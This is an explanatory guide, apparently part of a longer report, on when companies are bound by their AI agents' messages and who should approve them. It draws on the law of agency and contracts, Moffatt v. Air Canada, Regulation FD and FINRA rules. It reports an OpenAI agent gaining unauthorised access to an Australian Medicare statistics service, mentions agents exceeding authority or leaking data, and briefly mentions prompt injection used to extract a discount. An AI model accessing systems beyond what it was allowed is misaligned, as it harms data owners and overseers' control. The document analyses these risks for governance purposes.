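Sometimes the outsider doesn't know that anything has happened, and the company must tell them. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medicine spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* drew on documents tabled in the Australian parliament to establish the sequence, in Australian Eastern time:

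- **19 June, about 4–5am:** the agent gets into the service and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally after reviewing old test and training runs.
- **10 September, 2.42am:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12pm:** the agency's security staff find the email during a daily check of that inbox.

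The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email, so some of that delay occurred within the Australian government.

Sources differ on when OpenAI discovered the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says August. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* says mid-August in one place and July in another. The tabled documents fit either month, since they show only that OpenAI knew by 12 August. OpenAI waited at least 29 days before giving notice, or at least 41 if it found out in July. The Straits Times also dates the access to 18 June, probably because it was still that date in the United States.

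Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said it had since learned that it was better to do so even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

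Services Australia could have begun checking its systems as soon as it knew that an agent had got in and roughly when. A company can share those facts early, say what it is still investigating, and name someone to call. Waiting for the facts has some merit, because a hasty notice may contain errors. Still, immediate notice and regular updates, which OpenAI now promises, would have suited this case much better than one email after the investigation.

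TechRadar criticised the email's breezy tone and its sign-off, "Best", but the choice of address probably mattered more. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff took almost 36 hours to see it and were still confirming the vulnerability the following Monday. A call to the agency's head of security would probably have brought a quicker response.

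AISI moved faster after its own incident, stopping the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem. Before publishing its report, it notified GitHub and worked with it to warn the users the agents had contacted. AISI had an easier task because its security monitoring caught the activity while the tests were still running, whereas OpenAI was searching billions of old runs.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Australian government is considering making such reports mandatory, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome the requirement.

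## Is a company bound by what its agent tells an outsider?

A company is usually bound by what its agent tells an outsider if it set the agent up to deal with outsiders and the outsider had no reason to doubt the message. The company can rarely avoid being bound by showing that no employee approved the message. But many of the rules predate language models, and lawyers disagree about how to apply them. The rules also vary between countries. The next section covers additional rules for investors, mass mailings and the press.

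### How an employee binds a company

*Agency law* determines when one person's acts bind another. In the United States, courts often rely on a summary of it by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) distinguishes actual from apparent authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that both depend on a reasonable belief that comes from something the company said or did. Actual authority depends on the employee's belief, and apparent authority depends on the outsider's.

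Actual authority includes some discretion, because instructions never cover every detail. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant whose boss wants an urgent document delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, since the boss asked for speed and set no budget.

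*Apparent authority* can bind a company even when an employee breaks its rules. Suppose Brackwater names Dana its head of sales and privately tells her never to give a discount above 10%. She agrees to a 20% discount with a client who doesn't know about the limit. Brackwater probably has to honour the discount, because it gave her the title that the client relied on. If Brackwater later dismisses Dana without telling her clients, she may still be able to bind it until they have reason to doubt that she still has the job. But a stranger who merely claims to run Brackwater's sales team can't bind the company, because Brackwater did nothing to make the client believe the claim.

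A company can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, requires a conscious decision to approve the act, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. If Brackwater's finance director reads Dana's email and then invoices the client at 20% off, that is probably ratification, but an automatic invoice that nobody looked at probably is not.

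### Why software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) quotes the Restatement, which describes a computer program as an "instrumentality", or tool, of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, that person still bears the legal consequences.

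Brackwater therefore can't blame the software for an email, but its remaining defences are less clear. For Dana's discount, Brackwater could try to show that the client knew about the 10% limit. But if the AI agent is only a tool, it has no authority to exceed, and Brackwater might have to argue instead that the client should have recognised the price as a mistake.

Lawyers disagree on how far agency law should apply to AI agents. *Agentic AI Part II*, from the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, applies actual authority, apparent authority and ratification to them directly. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests only that apparent authority may matter to a court. Desai and Riedl think agency law should not be applied directly, and use it as a list of harms for software engineers to prevent. For an ordinary email about a price, these approaches should usually give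 the same result, because Brackwater gave the agent its mailbox and the client had no reason to doubt the reply.

### Contracts that no person has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model for American state laws, addresses contracts made by software. Under section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two companies' software can form a contract even if nobody knew what the software was doing or reviewed the terms. Software can also form a contract with an individual. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Act.

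Ordinary contract law still decides whether the parties agreed, and on what terms, so Section 14 does not make every email from an agent a contract. The Act's drafters reasoned that a company shows its intention by programming and using the machine. They assumed software would stay within its preset programming, but foresaw systems that might act autonomously and expected courts to adapt.

The Act gives individuals more protection from their own mistakes than it gives companies from mistakes made by their software. Suppose a customer mistakenly orders 1,000 licences instead of 100, and Brackwater's agent gives him no chance to correct the order. He can cancel if he reports the error promptly, returns what he received and has not benefited from it. If the agent makes the error, Brackwater has to rely on its contracts and the general law of mistake.

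UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted the more recent Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template for national laws, so it has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate model law meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the UNCITRAL law and other UNCITRAL texts.

UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the Model Law starts from the principle that a company bears the risk of its automated system's output. Article 5 of the Model Law prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes the system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

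Countries can also choose to enact Article 8, which limits that risk. It stops the other party from relying on an agent's action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. If Brackwater's agent quotes $9,000 for a $19,000 licence, a new client might reasonably assume the price was a promotion. A client that has paid the full price for three years would have a weaker case, and one offered the licence for $1 would have almost none.

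### An emailed acceptance, step by step

Suppose Brackwater tells its agent to finish this quarter's renewals from an account manager's mailbox. A client returns its contract with a new clause, under which Brackwater must refund 1% of the annual fee for every hour the service is down. The agent replies, "Yes, we accept the new clause", and signs with the account manager's name. Brackwater's policy requires the head of legal to approve such terms, but nobody asked her. In most American states, the main questions would be:

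1. **Was the reply an acceptance?** "Yes, we accept" is. "That looks fine, and I'll pass it to our lawyers" would not be.
2. **Does it matter that nobody read it?** No. Section 14 allows a contract to form without human review.
3. **Was it Brackwater's message?** Almost certainly. Brackwater gave the agent the mailbox and the job, and the Act treats an automatic order from a company's computer as the company's own. A name in an email can also serve as a signature.
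4. **Did the client have reason to doubt it?** Not from what it could see. It would have if the existing contract allowed changes only in a document signed by a director.
5. **Should the client have recognised a mistake?** A 1% refund is believable. A refund of the whole annual fee for every minute would not be.
6. **What did Brackwater do afterwards?** If the head of legal finds the email and says nothing while the client cancels its backup supplier, she makes Brackwater's position worse. She should object at once, although an objection cannot by itself undo a contract that has already formed.

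On these facts, the client can probably hold Brackwater to the clause.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a bereavement fare on Air Canada's website that day. The airline's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel.

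Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee put the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38, then applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. The following February, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. Moffatt did not get the refund, so brought a claim.

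Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

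Moffatt won on the ground of *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving someone misleading information that they reasonably rely on to their loss. Rivers found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

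He awarded $650.88 in damages for the difference between the full and reduced fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88 based on the ticket prices and charges he listed, but two addition errors of $10 each reduced the award.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which concerns careless information, rather than breach of contract. If a Brackwater client accepts the mistaken $9,000 quote, a contract claim might hold Brackwater to that price. But if the client learns of the mistake before spending money or turning down another offer, a negligent misrepresentation claim would give it little or nothing, because it has lost nothing by relying on the quote.

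*Moffatt* has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, with Moffatt representing himself and an employee representing the airline. Air Canada gave Rivers no information about the nature of its chatbot. It also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so Rivers did not have to decide whether those terms would have protected the airline.

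Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision's reasoning may help a business client less than a consumer, since a company with its own lawyers could struggle to show that it reasonably relied on an email that contradicted its signed contract.

### Consumer law

The UK's competition and consumer regulator, the CMA, similarly tells companies in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A company that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance itself is not legally binding.

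The CMA wants companies to test an agent before using it, have someone with appropriate experience regularly review its exchanges, and fix problems quickly, especially if the agent reaches many people. It doesn't ask them to approve every message, so Brackwater could pre-approve routine support replies and check samples of them later. The guidance concerns consumers, so it does not directly cover Brackwater's contracts with its business clients.

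### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The CMA also tells companies to let customers know they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. With such a notice, the engineer who switched off the backup job might have checked the advice first.

More generally, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this duty from 2 August 2026. The 2026 Omnibus amended the Act, so companies should check the date in the amended text.

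California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It bans using a bot online to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it. As passed, the law covers public-facing websites and applications, so it might not cover a private email from Brackwater's agent.

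Brackwater can avoid most of these distinctions by having the agent identify itself in every email, not sign as the account manager.

### Do labels, disclaimers or missing approvals protect the company?

An AI label doesn't stop a message from binding the company. The client can see from the label that an AI wrote the message, but the label gives no reason to think Brackwater won't honor it. Air Canada lost in *Moffatt* even though both sides implicitly accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee.

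A general warning that AI can make mistakes is probably weak protection too. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He did not consider an explicit warning, and one might have made it less reasonable to rely on the answer. In Britain, though, the CMA expects companies to answer consumers' questions about prices and rights accurately, and a wrong answer fails to do that even if the page carries a warning.

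A specific agreement with the client should work much better. Brackwater could write into its contracts that new prices and terms take effect only when a named director signs them. A client that had agreed to this could hardly claim that it reasonably took an email as final. Brackwater would also have to follow its own rule, because if it honours ten discounts that the agent agreed by email, the client has good reason to expect it to honour the eleventh.

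A missing internal approval gives Brackwater almost no protection, because the client can't see the company's approval policy. Brackwater is in a better position if the client knew that approval was still needed, for example because the agent had described its offer as subject to legal review. If an approver misses a wrong price and releases the message, Brackwater will find it harder to argue that the message was unauthorised.

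Brackwater has a stronger defence against a client who uses prompt injection to get a 90% discount. The client knows that Brackwater never intended the discount, and so would have trouble claiming to have reasonably relied on it.

A company is sometimes better off honouring its agent's mistake. Desai and Riedl mention a business whose chief executive honoured prices that its software had misquoted to customers. Honouring a small error may cost less than a dispute.

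### Unsettled questions

Contract law sometimes depends on what a company knew or intended, which is hard to determine when no person read the messages. Suppose a client tells Brackwater's agent that its clinics can't operate without a certain feature, and the next day an employee who never saw the email agrees to remove it. A court might have to decide whether Brackwater knew that the clinics needed the feature. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this, including a suggestion to look at how a company had designed and deployed its system, but decided to leave the question to judges.

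The Ninth Circuit's recent decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity* may help only indirectly, because it was about computer access and did not decide when an agent's promise binds anyone. LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* reports that the court treated an AI agent as a tool and held that its user, rather than Perplexity, which had built it, was accessing Amazon's computers. That fits the view that users answer for what their agents do.

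It can also be unclear which company is the user when one supplies the agent and another deploys it. UNCITRAL would consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For a renewal email from Brackwater's mailbox, all three factors point to Brackwater. If a fault in the supplier's software caused the mistake, Brackwater might be able to recover its loss from the supplier, but the Model Law leaves that claim to other law.

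## What approval do clients, partners, subscribers, investors and journalists each call for?

Very few laws require a company like Brackwater to have a person approve a message before it goes out. Most rules concern what a message contains, who receives it and what the company does after a mistake. Brackwater therefore has to choose its own approvers, and it should usually pick people who know the facts that the agent lacks. For example, the employee who looks after a client would approve a reply about that client's contract, and someone who knows what the company has already published would approve an answer to a shareholder.

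### Clients

Clients can often hold Brackwater to what its agent tells them, so mistakes about prices, refunds and deadlines can cost it money. The account manager should normally approve messages on these subjects, because she is most likely to remember an earlier promise. But she should approve only what she would be allowed to send herself. If she may offer discounts of up to 10%, a draft that offers 20% should go to the head of sales. A draft that gives a date for an unbuilt feature should go to the product manager, who knows whether the work is running late.

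Many smaller decisions can follow a rule. The finance director might let the agent refund up to $100 when the billing system shows that Brackwater charged a client twice. The agent could also quote the public price list and confirm delivery dates on the approved template. In these cases, the agent copies a fact from a system that employees already rely on, and a mistake does little harm.

Complaints are harder to sort. "The report is slow" is a request for support, and the agent can answer it. But suppose the engineer who switched off her backup job writes to say that Brackwater's advice cost her employer $3,000. A polite agent might apologise and say Brackwater was at fault, and her employer could quote that in a claim. The account manager and the head of legal should read any reply to a client who says it has lost money, mentions a lawyer or threatens to leave. In the meantime, the agent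 can send a pre-approved note that confirms receipt and names the employee who will reply.

When a message contains confidential information, the approver needs to check the recipient at least as carefully as the text. Client contracts often include a duty of confidentiality, and an accurate report sent to the wrong person can breach it. Suppose a man listed in a client's record writes from a private email address to ask for last month's usage report. The account manager may know that he left the client in May to join a competitor. The agent could send routine reports without approval to addresses the client has registered, and hold anything for a new address until a person has looked at it.

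### Partners

Brackwater's partners resell its product under long contracts, so one email can affect years of sales. Many such contracts let a party end the agreement, or stop it from renewing, by sending a formal notice before a deadline. If the agent sends a reseller this notice by mistake, the reseller may start selling a rival's software. The contract may also require notice by post or to a particular address, so an email that Brackwater did intend to send might have no effect. The head of legal or the manager responsible for the contract should approve every notice.

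The agent can also do damage by handling an incoming notice badly. A reseller might write a friendly email about a trade fair and mention in the fourth paragraph that it is giving 60 days' notice under clause 14. If the agent replies "Thanks, noted" and files the email, Brackwater could miss its chance to object or offer better terms. The agent should forward any email that mentions a clause, a breach, a deadline or the end of a contract, even if it seems to need no answer.

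A person should conduct negotiations, although the agent can prepare drafts. Suppose Brackwater has offered a reseller a 20% commission but would accept 25%. The reseller asks whether the rate is flexible, and the agent, which has read the internal notes, replies that it may be. The answer is honest but could cost Brackwater five percentage points. A human negotiator might prefer to say nothing yet, or to ask for something in return for a higher rate.

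Companies commonly keep a list of who may sign contracts and up to what value. Brackwater's might let the head of partnerships sign for up to $50,000 and require a director's signature above that. The agent should not be on the list. A name at the end of an email can serve as a signature, so the agent should not send an email accepting terms until someone with enough authority has approved it.

Some messages to partners are risky under competition law. In the EU and the UK, a supplier that sets a minimum price for its resellers will usually break the law, while American federal courts judge such arrangements case by case. If a reseller complains that another is undercutting it, an agent that tries to settle the complaint by asking the cheaper reseller to raise its prices could create evidence against Brackwater. An account manager without legal training might not see the problem either, so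 such a message should go to the head of legal.

The agent can still send partners many things under a pre-approval, including release notes, training dates, the public price list and meeting arrangements.

### Subscribers

Before a newsletter goes out, somebody at Brackwater needs to approve the mailing list as well as the text. Marketing email laws differ mainly in whether a company needs permission before emailing someone.

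In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a company send commercial email without the recipient's permission, including to people at other businesses. The sender's details and subject line must not mislead, and the message must include a postal address and a way to opt out that works for at least 30 days. Once someone opts out, the company has ten business days to stop. Because the Act covers commercial email, it probably would not have applied to the thank-you note that an agent sent to Rob Pike.

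Under the UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, a company generally needs consent to send marketing email to individuals, including sole traders, but not to other companies. The main exception lets it email people about products similar to what they were buying, or negotiating to buy, when they gave it their address. It must have offered them an easy way to refuse at the time, and must offer one again in every message. The EU's ePrivacy Directive has a similar rule for individuals but leaves the protection of companies to each member state.

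Suppose Brackwater's agent notices that 2,000 people in the customer records don't receive the newsletter, and adds them. In the United States, this may be lawful if none of them has opted out. In Britain, whether it's lawful depends on which of them are individuals and how Brackwater got their addresses. The customer records might not show this, so a person should approve every addition except when subscribers sign themselves up.

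The agent should need no approval to remove people from a mailing list. Some subscribers ignore the unsubscribe link and reply "please stop sending me this", and the agent can take them off the list at once. If it misunderstands, the subscriber misses a newsletter and can sign up again. If the request waits for approval while the marketing director is on holiday, Brackwater could miss the American deadline for honouring it.

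The agent also has to keep marketing out of messages sent for other reasons. A notice of planned maintenance can go to every client, including those who have opted out of marketing. If the agent adds a paragraph about an upgrade at 20% off, the notice may become marketing that Brackwater has sent to people who opted out. The pre-approval for maintenance notices should therefore fix the whole text, not only the subject.

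Two simple checks catch different mistakes in the newsletter itself. A *test send* delivers the finished newsletter to a few employees, who can see whether the links work and whether the greeting shows their name or "Dear FIRSTNAME". Someone who had no part in writing it compares the prices and dates with their sources. The marketing director then releases the newsletter to a list she has also approved.

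Brackwater could limit the damage further by sending the first 600 copies an hour before the rest. At the 50 cents per subscriber assumed earlier, a mistake would then cost $300 instead of $30,000, provided somebody noticed it within that hour. This works better for a broken link than for a subtly wrong claim about security.

### Investors

A listed company can get into trouble by giving important news to selected investors first, even if the news is true. The US markets regulator, the SEC, adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") to deal with this. *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which the SEC published when it adopted the rule, described companies that had given analysts or large investors early warning of their results. Those investors could make a profit, or avoid a loss, at the expense of everyone else. The SEC also worried that managers were using such information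 to reward analysts who wrote favourable reports.

eCFR's *§ 243.100 General rule regarding selective disclosure*, from the US government's online collection of regulations, applies to companies that file reports with the SEC, other than foreign private issuers. Assuming Brackwater is an American company listed in New York, it must publish any material nonpublic information it discloses to brokers, investment advisers, fund managers, people associated with them, or shareholders who could foreseeably trade on the information. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, or people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential.

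The SEC first proposed that Regulation FD cover disclosures to anyone outside the company. It narrowed the rule after companies objected that this would interfere with ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers and partners, and media organisations asked it to exclude the press. An agent that tells a client about a new feature is therefore unlikely to breach the rule, unless the client also owns shares and might trade on the news.

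The rule does not define "material". According to Sheppard Mullin, a law firm, courts ask whether a reasonable shareholder would probably consider the information important, and whether it would significantly change the total mix of information available. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the importance of an event that might not happen, such as a takeover, depends on both its likelihood and its size. An agent would find this hard to judge from one email. "We signed three hospitals last week" might be trivial, or an analyst might infer from it that Brackwater will beat its forecast.

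How quickly the company must publish depends on whether the disclosure was intentional. A disclosure is intentional if the person making it knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. The company must publish the information at the same moment if the disclosure is intentional, and "promptly" if it is not. Under eCFR's *§ 243.101 Definitions*, "promptly" means as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 24 hours or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever comes later.

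The time limit for publishing the information starts when a senior official learns of the disclosure and knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and nonpublic. Senior officials include directors, executive officers, and investor relations and public relations officers. Suppose Brackwater's agent emails an analyst this quarter's unpublished sales on a Tuesday afternoon, and the head of investor relations finds the email at 6pm. She has until 6pm on Wednesday to publish the figures. If she finds the email at 6pm on a Friday, she has until trading starts on Monday. In either case, she should publish sooner if she can.

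Nobody wrote these definitions with AI agents in mind. No person at Brackwater knew about the email to the analyst when the agent sent it, so the SEC would probably treat the disclosure as unintentional. It could take a harsher view if Brackwater had given the agent unpublished results and let it answer analysts unsupervised, since that might look reckless. The rule also covers only senior officials and people who regularly communicate with market professionals or shareholders, and an agent that answers both clients and shareholders doesn't clearly fit that description.

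#### The DraftKings case

The SEC brought a case against DraftKings, a sports betting company, over a post by an outside public relations firm that ran social media accounts for the company's chief executive. According to BCLP's *Social Media Posts Result in SEC Fines for Regulation FD Violations*, the post on 27 July 2023 said that DraftKings was "still seeing really strong growth in existing states". The SEC's summary, in a database kept by NYU Law, describes this as information about second-quarter earnings.

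Fortune (2024) reported that DraftKings' communications team alerted the firm immediately and the posts came down within half an hour. But the company did not give the information to all investors for another seven days. Covington's *Nonpublic Information Disclosed on CEO's Social Media Accounts* (2024) notes that the SEC treated the disclosure as unintentional, even though the firm was apparently authorised to post for the chief executive. DraftKings agreed to pay a $200,000 penalty for failing to publish the information promptly.

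An approval step did not prevent DraftKings' mistake. BCLP writes that DraftKings staff reviewed and approved the firm's content before publication, so either somebody approved this post or it went out without review. Deleting the post did not undo the mistake, because some people had already read it. If Brackwater's agent made the same mistake, it should first contact the head of investor relations, who can decide whether the company needs to publish the information.

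The case also shows that posting something online doesn't necessarily make it public. BCLP advises companies to tell investors in advance which social media accounts they will use for important news. The same caution applies to Brackwater's newsletter, because its 60,000 subscribers are only some of the people who might trade the company's shares.

#### What the agent can tell investors

The head of investor relations should approve answers to investors and consult the head of legal when unsure whether something is material. With pre-approval, the agent can send links to published results and the date of the next shareholder meeting. It should not answer questions about current trading, forecasts or unannounced deals. Even repeating an old forecast can be risky, because an analyst who asks in March about a figure from January may take the answer to mean that nothing has changed.

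Brackwater can make the pre-approved answers much safer by letting the agent for investor enquiries read only published documents. The agent then could not leak the quarter's sales, even after a prompt injection.

### FINRA's tiers of approval

FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerages, has long had rules on which of their messages need approval before use. These rules are a working example of tiered approval, though they don't apply to a software company like Brackwater.

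FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written messages by audience:

- **Retail communications** reach more than 25 retail investors within any 30 days. A registered principal, a supervisor with the appropriate qualification, must normally approve them before use.
- **Correspondence** reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days. The firm must supervise it but need not approve each message in advance.
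- **Institutional communications** go only to institutions, such as large pension plans. The firm needs written procedures for a principal's review. If some messages go out without prior review, it must also train its staff and check that they follow the procedures.

The 30-day window prevents a firm from avoiding approval by splitting a mailing into batches. Suppose a brokerage's agent sends a note about a new fund to 20 retail investors on 1 June and to ten more on 15 June. The note has reached 30 people within 30 days, so a principal should have approved it first. Brackwater could adopt a similar count for its own agent. The 90 renewal letters would then need approval as a group, even if the agent sent them one at a time. As a software company, Brackwater has no particular reason to use 25 and could choose a different number.

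The approval a message needs depends on its content as well as its audience. Retail communications that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products need only the same supervision as correspondence, as do posts in interactive online forums. Every message must still be fair and not misleading.

Firms must also file some retail communications with FINRA. The filing rule treats templates much as Brackwater treats its delivery-date replies, in that a firm need not refile a template if it only updates statistics or makes certain factual changes. The firm must keep a copy of each retail or institutional message and record which principal approved it or, if no principal approved it beforehand, who prepared or distributed it.

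#### How well approval has worked

A qualified principal must approve each communication before a firm files it with FINRA, whose staff then review it. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) gives the results of these reviews for 2023 to 2025. Although a principal had approved every communication, 24% of the 4,501 filed before first use and 10% of the 172,898 filed after first use did not comply with FINRA's standards.

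These rates don't show what share of mistakes the principals caught, because FINRA did not see the drafts they rejected. They also don't show how serious the failures were, and they mostly cover the types of communication that FINRA has singled out for filing. Still, a tenth of the larger group failed, so a company should not assume that a message is right because a qualified person approved it.

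New firms must file certain widely distributed communications in advance for a year, and about 69% of their 1,295 filings failed. Those 889 failures made up roughly four fifths of all failures among communications filed before use. Only about 13% of filings that contained funds' own performance rankings or comparisons failed. Brackwater could set a similar initial period, reviewing everything its agent writes for a new purpose during the first few months and then relaxing the checks on messages that have caused no trouble. FINRA can also order a firm that breaks the rules to file its communications in advance.

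#### FINRA's proposal to drop mandatory approval

In July 2026 FINRA proposed to end the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would write its own procedures and decide which ones need prior approval. It would have to consider eight factors:

1. how complex the product is, and how familiar the firm is with it;
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message;
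3. whether the message recommends an investment or promotes a product;
4. whether the product comes from an affiliate or another company;
5. whether the message appears tailored to a particular audience or person;
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons;
7. the medium and method of distribution;
8. any history of problems with such messages.

AI is one of FINRA's reasons. Under the current rule, the level of approval depends on how many people receive a message and whether it promotes something, which can be hard to determine for AI-generated text. A chatbot's answers can fall into any of the three categories, and the speed and volume of these messages make the problem worse.

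FINRA expects the proposal to cause no material loss of investor protection, because firms would remain responsible for everything they send. The proposal also requires training and follow-up checks wherever a firm gives up full prior review. But Corso (2026) reported in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* that a coalition of state regulators had urged FINRA to monitor brokerages' use of AI and social media more closely.

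FINRA has a good case for dropping approval of low-risk messages, since a principal who reads every harmless post has less time for the risky ones. Its figures give less support for trusting firms, at least new ones, to decide which messages are risky. Brackwater has the same problem with a new agent, because it has no record to help it judge which messages are safe.

The proposal is not in force. Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* explains that any change would need a separate SEC filing and SEC approval. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026.

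The SEC approved a different amendment on 15 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. Once it takes effect, it will let brokerages show investors projected performance under certain conditions. Brokerages may send projections only to investors with the resources and expertise to understand their risks. A brokerage's agent would therefore need to check that the recipient qualifies before sending one, even if a principal had approved the text.

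#### What FINRA says about AI agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, included a new section on generative AI, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). That section, FINRA's *GenAI*, warns that AI agents may act without human validation and approval, exceed the authority their user intended, or disclose sensitive data. It also warns that agents' work can be hard to trace when a task takes many steps.

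The report suggests that firms consider where to involve a person, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict what it can do. It gives no guidance on which of an agent's messages need approval. FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so an agent's note to 30 retail investors needs a principal's approval if the same note from an employee would.

FINRA executive Greg Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An investor relations officer knows without being told not to discuss sales with analysts in the week before results. Brackwater would have to give its agent that rule in writing, or block its access to the investor inbox that week.

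### Journalists

A company has no general right to withdraw what it has told a journalist. By custom, journalists treat a company's statements as *on the record*, meaning they can publish them and name the source, unless both sides agreed otherwise beforehand. An agent can't take an email off the record by ending it with "this is off the record", because the journalist has not agreed. A newspaper may correct a figure that the agent got wrong, but it has no error to correct if the agent disclosed an accurate, confidential figure.

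Companies usually let one spokesperson, or a small press team, speak for them. Brackwater's spokesperson should approve the exact words of any statement. If the agent drafts a quotation for the chief executive, as press officers often do, the chief executive should approve it too. Otherwise Brackwater would be attributing invented words to a real person.

The spokesperson should also arrange *embargoes*, under which a journalist receives news early and agrees not to publish it before a set time. If the agent emails 40 journalists the full announcement of the joint product, marked "embargoed until Thursday", those who never accepted the embargo may feel free to publish earlier. A careful press officer asks first and sends the announcement only to those who agree.

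A statement to a journalist can mislead investors, even though Regulation FD does not generally cover disclosures to the media. Suppose a journalist asks whether Brackwater is in talks to sell itself. The agent has no access to the board's papers, finds no sign of any talks and answers no. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a company had publicly denied merger talks that were under way, and shareholders who sold after the first denial sued. The Supreme Court held that such talks can be material even before the companies have agreed on a price.

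The usual solution is to decline to comment on every takeover rumour, true or false, because a company that denies only the false ones soon reveals which are true. Here, unusually, an agent might be more reliable than a talkative executive. The spokesperson can pre-approve one fixed sentence as the reply, but should see each enquiry, since a well-informed question may mean that somebody has leaked the news.

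Professional rules also put the responsibility on a person. Under the Public Relations Society of America's code of ethics, members should check that the information they release for an employer or client is accurate, and should correct their mistakes promptly. A press officer who doesn't read an agent's answers before they go to journalists would find it hard to meet the duty to check accuracy.

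Journalists often work to deadlines of a few hours. If approval arrives the next morning, the article may already have been published, saying that Brackwater did not respond and perhaps containing a mistake the company could have corrected. The agent can acknowledge the enquiry at once, give the spokesperson's telephone number and alert her. It can also send published press releases and photographs without approval. Before the agent pitches a story to journalists, the spokesperson should approve the pitch and the list of recipients.

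### The five audiences at Brackwater

The table applies these rules to Brackwater. **L** marks an entry based on law, **P** one based on professional rules or press custom, and **J** one based on judgement. An L means that the law determines whether the message is allowed, what it commits Brackwater to or what must follow it, even if the law does not require approval.

| Audience | Approver | Can be pre-approved | Always goes to a person |
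|---|---|---|---|
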